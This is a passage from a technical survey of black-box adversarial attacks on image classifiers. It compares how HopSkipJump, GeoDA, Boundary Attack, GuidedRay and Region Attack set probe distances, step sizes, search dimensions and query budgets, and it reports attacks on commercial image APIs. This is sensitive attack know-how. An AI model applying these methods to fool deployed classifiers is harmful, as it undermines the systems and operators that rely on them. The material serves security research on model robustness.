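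Qiu and colleagues reuse old queries more directly. They store the queries from the last few steps and include them in each new estimate. They also subtract the average of the probes' scores instead of the current image's score, which saves a query. In their test on a small classifier of handwritten digits, with three new queries per step, a standard gradient-estimation attack needed 1,629 steps on average. Their method, which also estimates curvature, needed 536 steps without stored queries and 403 with them. This cut the total from about 4,900 queries to 1,200, and most of the reduction came without the stored queries. The saving might be different on photographs, because the digit images have only 784 pixels.

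### Why the search dimension matters

The cosine formula suggests that an attacker should vary fewer values. With 50 directions, reducing the number of values from 268,203 to 12,288 raises the cosine by a factor of 4.7. The attacker would need about 22 times as many directions to get the same improvement on the full image.

However, 0.064 is the cosine between the estimate and only the part of the gradient that the smaller space can express. To find the estimate's cosine with the full gradient, the attacker has to multiply 0.064 by the cosine between that part and the full gradient.

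For a randomly chosen space, that second cosine would be about √(12,288 / 268,203) = 0.21, which exactly cancels the gain. Reducing the dimension therefore helps only if the smaller space captures more of the gradient than a random one would. If the attacker divides the image into blocks of k × k pixels and changes each block as a unit, the cosine must exceed 1/k, or 0.17 for 6 × 6 blocks.

Image gradients easily pass this test because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values. *Prior Convictions* averaged the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images over square blocks and found that the results still pointed in a similar direction to the originals, even with large blocks. It then ran Bandits against Inception-v3 with and without blocks of 6 × 6 pixels, allowing up to 10,000 queries per image. The blocks reduce the number of values to about 7,500.

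| Attack | Failures, L∞ | Failures, L2 | Average queries, L∞ | Average queries, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 34.4% | 1,735 | 2,938 |
| Bandits without blocks | 11.6% | 30.4% | 1,214 | 2,421 |
| Bandits with blocks | 4.6% | 15.5% | 703 | 999 |

The query averages cover only the images on which NES succeeded, so harder images don't distort the comparison. Under the L2 limit, the running estimate alone helped only a little, while the blocks halved the failures and cut the queries by 59%. Under the L∞ limit, both changes made a large difference.

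Rounding also does less harm in a smaller space. Berahas and colleagues calculated when one-sided probes along every coordinate are guaranteed to estimate the gradient with an error smaller than its length. With L = 2 and scores rounded to four decimals, that length must exceed 10.4 in a space of 268,203 dimensions, but only 2.2 in one of 12,288.

### Ways to choose a smaller space

The easiest way to reduce the dimension is to search for a small pattern and enlarge it. Du and colleagues report that ZOO found its changes on a small image and scaled them up to full size. Bandits does much the same by applying one change to every pixel in a block.

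In their own attack, Du and colleagues use tiling, which applies the same change everywhere in the image. This makes sense for their plain grey starting image but less so for a photograph, where the same change may not be useful everywhere. They choose the tile size during their warm-up, using the entropy of the model's outputs.

Another option is to build the change from low-frequency waves only. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that improved both NES and the Boundary Attack by limiting them to low frequencies. The SimBA results are consistent with this, since wave patterns lowered the true class's probability more often than single-pixel changes did.

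An attacker can go further and use a formula that generates a texture from a few parameters. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) does this, and searches over the parameters instead of the pixels. This makes the search very easy, but extra queries won't help if no texture of that kind fools the model.

The choice of directions also matters when the number of probes is close to the dimension. With as many random patterns as dimensions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is only 0.71. The same number of orthogonal directions would measure the whole gradient, apart from curvature and score errors. When there are far more dimensions than probes, random and orthogonal directions do almost equally well.

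### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation doesn't need a gradient. The attacker fits a statistical model to all the scores seen so far and uses it to choose the next query. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs have similar scores. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024) gives its prediction for an untried input x:

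mean = kᵀK⁻¹y

variance = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here y lists the scores so far, k lists the similarity of x to each input already tried, K holds the similarities among those inputs, and k(x, x) is the similarity of x to itself. When x is close to earlier inputs, the mean is close to their scores and the variance is small. The variance grows as x moves away from all of them.

The attacker then queries the input with the greatest expected improvement over the best score so far, updates the model, and repeats. An input can rank highly because its predicted score is good or because that prediction is very uncertain. The attacker doesn't need to set a probe distance, but the similarity function has settings, including how quickly similarity fades with distance.

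Bayesian optimization works poorly in many dimensions. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) calls it practically infeasible for the 268,203 values of an ImageNet picture. In a space that large, nearly every new input is far from all the earlier ones, so the surrogate model has little nearby data to base its predictions on. The attacker therefore first has to choose a much smaller space to search.

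Ru and colleagues, whose attack uses scores, let the queries decide how small. They compare several possible dimensions and choose the one for which the statistical model best explains the queries so far. The standard measure for this is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model would have assigned to the observed scores. For T queries its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log det K − (T/2) log 2π

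The first term improves when the scores fit the assumed pattern of similarity. The second penalises a model flexible enough to fit almost any scores. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019) uses the same measure to choose the settings of the similarity function, but not the dimension.

Choosing the dimension this way takes extra computing time but no extra queries, which is a clear advantage over testing each candidate on the target model. It is less reliable at the start, when several dimensions may fit the few available scores about equally well. A good statistical fit also doesn't guarantee that the chosen space contains a successful change.

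Shukla and colleagues fix the dimension of the search space in advance. In one ImageNet example, they search 972 values (3 × 18 × 18) and expand them into a 224 × 224 image. After trying several alternatives, they use low-frequency waves for L2 attacks and enlarged blocks for L∞ attacks. With budgets of up to 1,000 queries, they report success rates 2 to 10 times those of earlier attacks. This shows that a small space can work with few queries, but because their target model returned only labels, it doesn't measure how much Bayesian optimisation gains from scores.

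### Where published values come from

The formula for the best probe distance is simple, but the main attacks don't use it. *Prior Convictions* notes that a shorter distance is more accurate, but noise and limited precision make it less reliable. It concludes that the distance is "in practice" "a tunable parameter".

| Attack | Probe distance | New queries per step | Values searched | How the authors chose |
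|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (Ilyas and colleagues) | 0.001 | 50 | 268,203 | No explanation given |
| Bandits, L∞ (*Prior Convictions*) | 0.1 | 2 | About 7,500 | Grid search |
| Bandits, L2 (*Prior Convictions*) | 0.01 | 2 | About 7,500 | Grid search |
| Digit attack (Qiu and colleagues) | 0.5 | 3 | 784 | Best performance |

The probe distances in the table are not directly comparable. NES multiplies σ by a pattern of length √d, while Bandits uses noise of length about 1 and adds it to the running gradient estimate. A probe distance of 0.001 in NES can therefore move an image further than 0.01 in Bandits.

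The value of 0.5 is surprisingly large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it is half the full range, and scores at that distance give little information about the slope at the current image. Qiu and colleagues chose their settings for the best performance and did not derive this value. Long probes may help when a confident classifier's score is almost flat around the image, but they did not test that explanation. Their method also estimates curvature, and short probes affect that estimate more than the gradient estimate.

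*Prior Convictions* also used a grid search to tune NES. The best settings it found were 100 samples per step with a step size of 0.01 for L∞ attacks, and 10 samples per step with a step size of 0.3 for L2 attacks. So the best number of samples can differ tenfold on the same classifier when the distance measure and step size change.

The same authors ran the grid search on Inception-v3 and used the resulting settings unchanged on two other classifiers. Bandits still failed less often than NES in three of the four comparisons. But in L2 attacks on VGG16, Bandits failed on 17.2% of images and NES on 11.6%. They don't report how many queries the grid search used, and those queries don't count toward the 10,000-query limit for each attack.

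## How should probes and steps be sized when the model returns only a label?

A score usually changes at least slightly whenever the image does, but a label changes only at the decision boundary. If an attacker places small probes around a correctly classified photograph, the model normally returns the same label for all of them, so the attacker can't tell which direction was best. Label-only attacks therefore place their probes at the boundary.

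Even at the boundary, probes can be too short or too long. *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) tested copies of a point on the boundary of an ImageNet classifier, adding different amounts of random noise. When the noise was very weak, the model misclassified every copy, because the search for the boundary always stops slightly on the misclassified side and the noise couldn't bring any copy back across. When the noise was very heavy, the model also misclassified every copy, because the noise alone spoiled the picture. *GeoDA* therefore chooses a noise level at which about half the probes get the correct label.

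Queries provide the most information when half the probes keep the wrong label. Each query then provides one bit, compared with about 0.47 bits when 90% of probes keep it and 0.08 bits when 99% do.

### How far a probe must reach

The probe distance that gives an even split depends on how close the current image is to the boundary. Suppose the image is a distance s from a locally flat boundary, and the attacker places probes a distance δ from the image in random directions. In d dimensions, a random direction is nearly parallel to the boundary, so only about δ/√d of the probe's length is perpendicular to it. The share of probes that cross is therefore about the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds s√d/δ.

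| Probe distance δ | Share of probes that cross |
|---|---|
| s√d / 3 | 0.1% |
| s√d | 16% |
| 3s√d | 37% |
| 10s√d | 46% |

For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is 388, so a probe has to be hundreds or thousands of times longer than the gap between the image and the boundary. But if the probe is too long, the boundary is no longer roughly flat over its length. An attacker who wants short probes therefore has to get very close to the boundary first.

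### HopSkipJump step by step

Chen and colleagues build their attack on this idea. For an untargeted attack, they mix more and more random noise into the original image until the model gets it wrong. For a targeted attack, they start from an image of the target class. Each round then has three steps:

1. The attacker runs a binary search along the line between the misclassified image and the original. Each query tests the midpoint and halves the remaining interval. The search ends just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
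2. In round t, the attacker sends B = 100√t probes around this point and estimates a direction from their labels.
3. The attacker moves the image in that direction, away from the boundary and deeper into the misclassified region. The next binary search brings it back to the boundary, ideally at a point closer to the original.

The estimate in the second step is

ĝ = (1 / (B − 1)) · Σ_b (φ_b − φ̄) · u_b

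Here u_b is a random direction of length 1, φ_b is +1 if the probe keeps the wrong label and −1 if it doesn't, and φ̄ is the average of the φ_b. Subtracting φ̄ from each φ_b helps when the probes split unevenly. If 90 of 100 probes keep the wrong label, φ̄ is 0.8, so those 90 get a weight of 0.2 each and the other ten get −1.8 each. Each group's weights total 18 in magnitude, so the 90 uninformative probes no longer dominate the sum.

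At the boundary, labels can estimate the gradient about as well as paired scores do with the same number of queries. If the boundary is flat and the labels split evenly, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.8·√(B/d), where B is the number of labels and d is the number of input dimensions. On a 299 × 299 colour image, 100 labels give a cosine of 0.015, while NES gets 0.014 from 100 scores in pairs. A label is cruder than a pair of scores, but it takes one query instead of two. One-sided score probes, which also take about one query each, would reach 0.019. Label-only attacks are probably held back more by starting far from the original image and having to return to the boundary in every round.

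The binary searches that return the image to the decision boundary use a noticeable share of a small budget. For L2 attacks, Chen and colleagues stop each search when the interval is d^(−3/2) of its original length, which takes 26 queries on a 224 × 224 colour image. Five rounds use about 840 queries for probes and 156 for binary searches, including a final one, for a total of about 1,000. Binary search also assumes that the model always gives the same label to the same image. A later variant, PopSkipJump, drops this assumption.

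### HopSkipJump's probe distance

Even an average over infinitely many probes can point in a slightly wrong direction if the boundary curves. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on this bias:

cosine ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

The cosine compares the average estimate with the true gradient. S is the margin with its sign reversed, ‖∇S‖ is the length of its gradient, and L limits how fast that gradient changes. The probe distance δ and the dimension d appear only as the product δd, so δ must shrink as 1/d to keep the same guarantee. A 224 × 224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a 32 × 32 one, so its probes should be 49 times shorter. The theorem shows that such probes are short enough, but longer ones may also work.

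Their formula is δ = D/d, where D is the distance between the original image and the misclassified image from which the binary search starts. Their appendix, however, gives a value ten times as large. The table above suggests why this factor matters. The binary search can leave a gap s of up to D/d^(3/2), and at that maximum s√d equals D/d. As few as 16% of the shorter probes might cross the boundary, compared with at least 46% of the longer ones.

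Both distances are tiny. With D = 10 on a 224 × 224 colour image, the longer one is 0.00066 for the whole image, or about 0.0000017 per value. As with NES, saving such a probe as an ordinary image file would erase almost all of the change, so an attacker who can only upload files needs much longer probes.

Chen and colleagues tested probe distances of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 times the proposed distance on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They compared each gradient estimate with the true gradient, which they could compute because they had the model. The proposed distance gave the highest cosine similarity on average. Subtracting the average label improved the estimate further, especially at badly chosen distances, where the labels were split very unevenly.

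They took these measurements in rounds 10 to 60, though. With 100 probes in the first round, an attacker has used about 1,900 queries on probes before round 10. The test supports the formula but doesn't cover the rounds that an attacker limited to 1,000 queries can reach.

### HopSkipJump's step size

The step size in round t is a fraction of the current distance from the original:

ξ_t = ‖x_t − x*‖ · t^(−q)

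Here x_t is the image on the boundary and x* is the original. Chen and colleagues prove that the attack converges to a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle, provided that q is strictly between 1/2 and 1 and the attacker knows the exact gradient. The nearest misclassified image is such a point, but points further away can be too. If r is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line from x* to x_t, then 1 − r is at most c · t^(q−1) for some constant c, so a smaller q gives a faster guaranteed rate of convergence.

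The attack itself uses q = 1/2, just outside the range the theorem covers. The proof requires t^(−2q) to shrink faster than 1/t, and at q = 1/2 the two shrink at the same rate. This makes little difference in practice, because the theorem is a poor guide to an attack of five rounds. The constant c is unknown, and the attacker has only a rough estimate of the gradient.

With q = 1/2, the first step equals the distance to the original, and the fourth is half that distance. If the model no longer gives the wrong label after a step, the attacker halves the step and tries again. A step that is eight times too long uses only three extra queries, but the procedure never lengthens a step that is too short.

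Chen and colleagues compared this rule with several others, all with the same halving:

| Step rule | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Distance divided by √t | Best |
| Distance divided by t | Slightly slower |
| Full distance in every round | Slightly slower |
| Grid search in every round | Extra queries at first, similar speed later |
| Constant 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0 | Worse |

The grid search tried a range of step sizes in each round and kept the one that brought the image closest to the original. Even with access to the real target model, it did no better than the formula, which didn't need the search's extra queries. Scaling the step with the distance seems to matter more than exactly how fast the step shrinks.

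### Adjusting steps by acceptance rate

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack adjusts its two step sizes as it runs, based on how often each kind of step succeeds, instead of setting them by a formula. Both sizes are fractions of the current distance from the original.

The attacker adjusts the length of the sideways step so that about half of the attempts succeed, because if the boundary is almost flat over that length, a random sideways step has about an equal chance of ending on either side. If the success rate is much lower, the boundary curves too much at that scale and the step should be shorter. After a successful sideways step, the attacker tries a small step towards the original image. The attacker also shortens this second step if too few attempts succeed and lengthens it if too many do. The second step usually has to get smaller as the image approaches the original, and the attack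 has converged when the step's length reaches zero.

A success rate takes many trials to measure accurately. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by 9 percentage points over 30 trials and by 5 over 100. An attacker with 1,000 queries could use 100 of them to distinguish 50% from 40%, and by then the image may have moved to a part of the boundary with a different shape. The measured rate for the step towards the original is even noisier, because the attacker tries that step only after a successful sideways move.

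Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, ran into this problem when they tested the attack with fewer than 15,000 queries. The success rates were very noisy, and using them to adjust the steps made the attack worse. They replaced the rule with a simpler one that doesn't estimate a rate. The attacker shortens both steps after each failure and restores their original lengths after a success or 50 failures in a row.

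Brunner and colleagues also changed the starting values, using 5% of the current distance for the sideways step and 0.2% for the step towards the original. The code of Brendel and colleagues sets both to 1%. With the new values, steps succeeded more often and the attack got stuck less, but a step of 0.2% is slow. Even if each of 1,000 queries produced a successful step of full length, the image would still be 14% of its starting distance from the original.

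Brunner and colleagues found that after about 10,000 queries, the reset rule wasted many queries by returning to long steps too often. They suggest bringing back part of the original rule at that stage, or gradually shortening the steps. They don't give figures comparing the reset rule with the original, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Results from Chen and colleagues fit the complaint, though they don't show that the adjustment rule is the cause. In their untargeted ImageNet test, the Boundary Attack's median L2 distance fell only from 36.9 after 1,000 queries to 32.0 after 5,000, then to 2.7 by 20,000. HopSkipJump's median was already 2.3 after 5,000.

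Brunner and colleagues gained more from changing the directions of the steps. They tested targeted attacks on ImageNet and counted an attack as successful if the L2 distance was below 25.89. With their step rule, the Boundary Attack succeeded on 3% of images after 1,000 queries and 33% after 15,000. Replacing the independent noise in each pixel with smooth, low-frequency patterns raised these rates to 8% and 57%. The attack also needed the 50-failure reset very rarely, where before it had needed it often.

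### Dividing queries among rounds

GeoDA, an attack by Rahmati and colleagues, has no step size. The attacker estimates the normal, which is the direction at right angles to the boundary, then searches along it from the original image until the label changes. The attacker then estimates the normal again at this new boundary point. The main settings left to choose are the noise level and the number of queries in each round.

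Rahmati and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the queries. Suppose that with perfect estimates, each round would reduce the excess distance, meaning the distance beyond the smallest possible one, to a fraction λ of what it was. Later rounds then also shrink any error from an early round, while an error in the last round remains in full. The total error from noisy estimates is proportional to

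Σ_t λ^(T−t) · r_t / √N_t

where T is the number of rounds, r_t is the distance from the original in round t and N_t is the number of queries in that round. For a fixed total, this sum is smallest when N_t is proportional to (λ^(−t) · r_t)^(2/3). If the distance barely changes between rounds, each round should get λ^(−2/3) times as many queries as the one before.

The attack uses λ = 0.6, so each round gets about 41% more queries than the one before. The first round gets about 70 queries, and the number of rounds is calculated from that, which gives about six rounds when 1,000 queries are available for the estimates.

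| Round | HopSkipJump, starting at 100 | GeoDA rule, six rounds in 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 141 | 85 |
| 3 | 173 | 119 |
| 4 | 200 | 168 |
| 5 | 224 | 236 |
| 6 | Over budget | 332 |

With so few rounds, the assumption that the distance barely changes is doubtful. If the distance falls by 30% from one round to the next, the full formula gives an increase of only 11% in queries, rather than the simplified rule's 41%. The simplified rule may therefore save too many queries for the end of a short attack.

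Rahmati and colleagues chose 0.6 by running the attack on ten images left out of the main test. Results were worst for values near the two extremes, which put all queries into one round or divide them equally among the rounds. The queries used for this tuning don't count toward each attack's budget.

On 350 ImageNet images, GeoDA reached a median L2 distance of 11.8 after 1,000 queries, compared with 14.6 for HopSkipJump and 47.9 for the Boundary Attack. Restricting GeoDA to low-frequency patterns reduced its distance to 8.2. After 20,000 queries, the restriction made almost no difference (1.01 with it, 1.06 without). A smaller search dimension therefore helped most when queries were scarce, as the cosine formula suggests.

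GeoDA depends on the boundary being nearly flat. According to *CGBA Curvature aware Geometric Black box Attack* (2023), a search along the estimated normal can miss a strongly curved boundary, and the paper's attack searches along a semicircle instead. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* gives a way to estimate the boundary's curvature with few queries. In principle, an attacker could also use that estimate to decide how long the probes may be.

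### Measuring how far to turn

*TtBA* (Wang, Zuo et al., 2025) measures how far to change direction in each step. It combines the current direction from the original image with the estimated normal, using a weight k. At k = 0, the direction stays the same. As k grows, the distance from the original image to the boundary along the new direction first falls and then rises, returning to its starting value at a weight called k_bridge.

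The attacker finds k_bridge by binary search, which needs only labels because each step checks whether the image at the old distance in the new direction is still misclassified. The attacker then uses two thirds of k_bridge as the weight. Wang, Zuo and colleagues found empirically that this is close to the best weight, which would be half of k_bridge if the distance fell and rose symmetrically. This improves on a fixed schedule because the size of each turn depends on the boundary around that image.

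### Finding a direction before refining it

All these rules assume that the attacker already has a useful misclassified image. An untargeted attacker can usually get one by adding noise. A targeted attacker can start from any image of the target class, but it may be very far from the original. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* argues that attacks based on the shape of the boundary waste queries at this stage. Its attack first uses the edges in the target-class image to bring it closer to the original, and needs nearly 70% fewer queries when queries are limited. The attacker can then switch to a method such as HopSkipJump.

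*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly divides the query budget between finding a direction and refining it. It considers only directions that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount. To find one that leads to the target class, the attacker alters an image of that class, for example by rotating it or changing its colours, and records whether each pixel value is higher or lower than in the original. The attacker then queries one point in that direction. If the model returns the target class, the attacker finds the boundary by binary search. Otherwise, the attacker tries another direction.

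The refinement comes from RayS, an earlier label-only attack. The attacker reverses the direction of a block of values, keeps the change if the boundary gets closer, and moves on to smaller blocks. This requires no probe distance or step size.

In targeted attacks, Yuan and colleagues let the search run until it finds a direction or uses up the query budget. Refinement uses any remaining queries. The table shows success rates with one target-class image.

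| Dataset and L∞ bound | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | HopSkipJump | 3.5% | 8.7% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.03 | GuidedRay | 2.3% | 5.3% | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.03 | HopSkipJump | 0.4% | 1.4% | 16.6% |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 35.5% |

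On ImageNet, finding a direction is the main obstacle. In a separate test that allowed up to 10,000 queries for the search alone, GuidedRay found a direction for only 42.0% of images, hardly more than the 40.2% on which the full attack succeeded within 5,000 queries. The average search took 6,264 queries, counting each failure as 10,000. Excluding failures, the average works out to about 1,100 queries on ImageNet and 390 on CIFAR-10. Many ImageNet attacks with a budget of 1,000 queries would therefore end before refinement began.

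Having more images of the target class helps far more than adjusting the split. Using 30 images instead of one raised the success rate on ImageNet at 1,000 queries from 24.6% to 50.9%. Refinement also matters, at least on CIFAR-10, where the success rate at 1,000 queries fell from 31.3% to 14.9% when random block changes replaced the RayS method.

Yuan and colleagues report two figures that are hard to reconcile. They found that 47.2% of directions taken directly from ImageNet target-class images pass the one-query test, but when they checked such directions at 200 distances each, only 10.1% reached the target class at any distance. A direction that passes the one-query test should normally pass the fuller check too.

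For untargeted attacks, GuidedRay limits the search to 50 queries, which is 5% of a 1,000-query budget. The search made little difference on ImageNet at an L∞ bound of 0.03. GuidedRay and the original RayS, which skips the search, both succeeded on 67.6% of images after 1,000 queries, while HopSkipJump succeeded on 12.6%.

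## Can a short warm-up on the target model pick the settings?

A warm-up is worthwhile only if it saves more queries than it uses. Du and colleagues ran Region Attack both with a warm-up and with fixed settings, which tests this directly.

### How Region Attack works

The attacker starts with a plain grey image (every value is 0.5) and changes it, with no limit on distortion, until the model assigns it to a chosen target class. Grey leaves equal room to make each pixel lighter or darker, and the image contains no object for the model to recognise. Each step uses a version of NES that scores images by the target class's probability. The attacker draws random noise for one square tile, such as 64 × 64 pixels, and repeats it to fill the 299 × 299 image. After estimating a direction from several such patterns, the attacker mixes in part of the previous direction, moves every value up or down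 by a fixed amount and checks the predicted label.

Classifiers learn to recognise objects at different positions and sizes, so Du and colleagues expected that a small repeated pattern could be enough to fool them. Shrinking the tile from 256 pixels wide to 32 cuts the number of values to estimate by a factor of 64, which makes the estimate about eight times more accurate for the same number of queries. But a 32-pixel tile can only hold a fine texture, and some classes may need larger shapes.

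### Ranking the tile sizes

To choose a size, the attacker runs a short attack of t₀ steps with each candidate. After each step, the attacker computes h from the model's probabilities p:

h = Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The score for a tile size is the rise in h from its lowest point:

Δh = (h after step t₀) − (lowest h in steps 1 to t₀)

The attacker keeps the size with the largest Δh. Du and colleagues call h entropy, but it is the negative of Shannon's entropy, so h is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one class and about −6.9 when the probability is spread evenly over 1,000 classes. They write that h first falls and then rises in most targeted attacks. This means that the probability first spreads out from the original class and then concentrates on the target class.

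Here are two invented examples:

| Tile | h after each of four steps | Lowest h | Δh | Variance of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0, −2.0, −2.5, −1.5 | −2.5 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| B | −1.0, −2.5, −3.5, −4.0 | −4.0 | 0 | 1.31 |

The attacker would choose tile A, although tile B changed the model's output more. With tile B, the model was still losing confidence when the warm-up ended, and it might have reached the target class sooner in a full attack. If the model is still losing confidence with every candidate, they all score 0 and the warm-up can't rank them. Also, h rises when the model becomes sure of any class, not only the target.

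Du and colleagues also describe the rule as choosing the size with the largest "variance" of entropy. Taken literally, this would favour tile B. They probably meant the variation Δh from their formula, but anyone reimplementing the attack has to choose between the two readings.

The warm-up takes 200 queries. If it covers the four sizes that Du and colleagues tested, each size gets 50. They don't report t₀ or the number of queries per step. With one step of 50 queries, the last value of h would also be the lowest, so every size would score 0. Five steps of ten queries would give the rule several values of h to compare, but with only five pairs per step, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients on a 64 × 64 tile is only about 0.02. Luck would then have a large effect on which size is chosen.

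### Did the selection help?

Du and colleagues first attacked InceptionV3 with 20 target classes. Every attack succeeded.

| Tile size | Average queries |
|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1,344 |
| 64 × 64 | 1,012 |
| 128 × 128 | 1,408 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,297 |
| Chosen in a warm-up | 1,033 |

They list the 200 warm-up queries in a separate column and don't say whether the average of 1,033 includes them. It probably doesn't, though the evidence is slight. For each fixed size, the total over the 20 targets is an exact multiple of 21, as it would be if every step used 20 queries for the estimate and one to check the label. The total with selection, 20,665, is one more than a multiple of 21. Subtracting the 4,000 warm-up queries, in case the total includes them, leaves 12 more than a multiple, which is a worse fit.

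In a larger test with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as targets, selection averaged 1,945 queries, compared with 1,701 for a fixed 64-pixel tile. The table compares selection with fixed sizes under both readings.

| Selection compared with | If the average includes the warm-up | If the warm-up is extra |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 32, 20 targets | 311 fewer queries | 111 fewer |
| Fixed 64, 20 targets | 21 more | 221 more |
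| Fixed 128, 20 targets | 375 fewer | 175 fewer |
| Fixed 256, 20 targets | 1,264 fewer | 1,064 fewer |
| A random choice of the four, 20 targets | 482 fewer | 282 fewer |
| Fixed 64, 1,000 targets | 244 more | 444 more |

Either way, the warm-up works better than a poor or random choice of size but worse than a size of 64. Du and colleagues recommend it for attackers who don't know a suitable size in advance, and their results support this recommendation.

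If the 1,033 queries include the 200-query warm-up, the attack itself took only 833, well below the 1,012 for the best fixed size. Choosing a size for each target would then be better than using one good size for all of them, but not if the 1,033 queries exclude the warm-up. The larger test makes the advantage doubtful, because selection there averaged 1,745 queries even after subtracting 200, still slightly more than the fixed tile.

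Twenty targets are too few to rank the sizes reliably. At size 32, one target, the tench (a fish), took about 6,000 queries. Without it, the average would fall from 1,344 to about 1,100, much closer to the result for size 64. But the larger test confirms that 32 is a worse choice than 64. With a momentum of 0.7, size 32 averaged 2,941 queries, compared with 1,734 for size 64.

The attacks with fixed sizes on 20 targets used 121,233 queries in total. An attacker who uses size 64 because of this experiment benefits from those queries without making them, and a comparison of averages doesn't count them.

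### When a warm-up pays for itself

If the attack can run until it succeeds, a warm-up is worthwhile when it saves more queries on average than it uses. A 200-query warm-up must save more than 20% of the queries in an attack that would otherwise take 1,000, but only 5% in one that would take 4,000.

With a fixed budget of Q queries, the attack has only Q − W left after the warm-up. If the chosen setting makes every attack f times as fast, those remaining queries do the work of f × (Q − W) queries at the old setting. The success rate therefore rises only if

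f > Q / (Q − W)

| Query budget | Speed-up needed, W = 200 | Speed-up needed, W = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 500 | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 5,000 | 1.04 | 1.01 |

If the averages reported for the 20 targets leave out the warm-up, selection made the attack 1.3 times as fast as with size 32, 1.4 times as fast as with size 128 and 2.2 times as fast as with size 256. At a budget of 1,000, all three speed-ups exceed the required 1.25, the first two only narrowly. At 500, only the speed-up over size 256 is large enough, and at 250 none is. Selection made the attack no faster than with size 64, so no budget would justify the warm-up if the alternative is size 64. These figures assume that the speed-up is the same for easy and hard targets, which Du and colleagues did not test.

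Many attacks also finish early, which the averages don't show. With a fixed 64-pixel tile and a momentum of 0.7, 252 of the 1,000 attacks took between 500 and 999 queries. A 200-query warm-up would add 20% to 40% to each of those. An attacker could instead begin with a standard size and test others only if the attack is still failing after, say, 1,000 queries. This would limit the warm-up to the targets where a better size could save the most queries, but the attacker would lose some or all of the progress made so far. Du and colleagues tried only the warm-up at the start.

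Their rule also needs probabilities for all classes. When they repeated the attack on InceptionV3 with only the top 20 scores visible, they fixed the tile at 64 pixels. Their two commercial targets also returned only a short list of scores, which did not add up to 1. The attack still worked on both, taking about 5,000 queries to make Clarifai's food detector label the image an apple with 90% confidence and about 3,900 to make purple heron the top answer of Baidu's animal identifier.

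### Momentum without a warm-up

Du and colleagues chose the momentum in advance, and this helped more reliably than choosing the tile size for each target. The new direction is

g_t = η · g_{t−1} + (1 − η) · (new estimate)

where η is the momentum. At η = 0, the attacker uses only the newest estimate. On the 1,000 targets with a 64-pixel tile, the results were:

| Momentum | Average queries | Average L2 distance from the grey image |
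|---|---|---|
| None | 1,959 | 18.2 |
| 0.4 | 1,701 | 24.3 |
| 0.7 | 1,734 | 35.3 |

A momentum of 0.4 reduced the number of queries by 13%. Momentum requires no extra queries during the attack because the attacker only has to store the previous direction. In a separate test on 20 targets, Du and colleagues tried values from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The average number of queries fell as momentum increased to about 0.7, then rose. Any value between 0.4 and 0.7 therefore seems reasonable, and a warm-up to choose between them could save very few queries.

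The formula helps explain why a momentum of 0.9, common in other kinds of optimisation, is too high here. After many steps, the random error in g is about the same as in a plain average of (1 + η) / (1 − η) independent estimates, which is about 2 estimates at η = 0.4, 6 at 0.7 and 19 at 0.9. An attack that spends 1,000 queries at 50 per step has only 20 steps, so at 0.9 the attacker would still be following directions from near the start. Du and colleagues also point out that the attacker moves each value by the sign of g alone, so with high momentum the signs rarely change and the image keeps moving the same way.

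Raising momentum from zero to 0.7 also almost doubled the average L2 distance the image moved. This doesn't matter for a grey image without a distortion bound, but an attacker with a tight L2 limit might reach that limit sooner.

### Sharing one warm-up among many images

An attacker who plans to attack many images can run one warm-up and use the result for all of them. In *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) do this for PSBA, a label-only attack. Its main setting is the scale, the resolution at which the attacker generates trial changes before enlarging them to full image size.

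The attacker starts at a scale of 7 × 7 with ten pairs of images, each made up of an image to imitate and a starting image from another class. For each pair, the attacker runs ten steps with 100 probes each, then measures the distance between the altered image and the one it should resemble. If the average distance is no greater than at the previous scale, the attacker doubles the scale and repeats the test. Otherwise, the attacker goes back to the previous scale and uses it for every later image.

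This search works if performance improves up to one best scale and then gets worse. Zhang and colleagues expect such a peak because a larger scale captures more of the gradient but makes the estimate noisier. They don't establish exactly when there is only one peak. With ten pairs, an unlucky result could also end the search too early.

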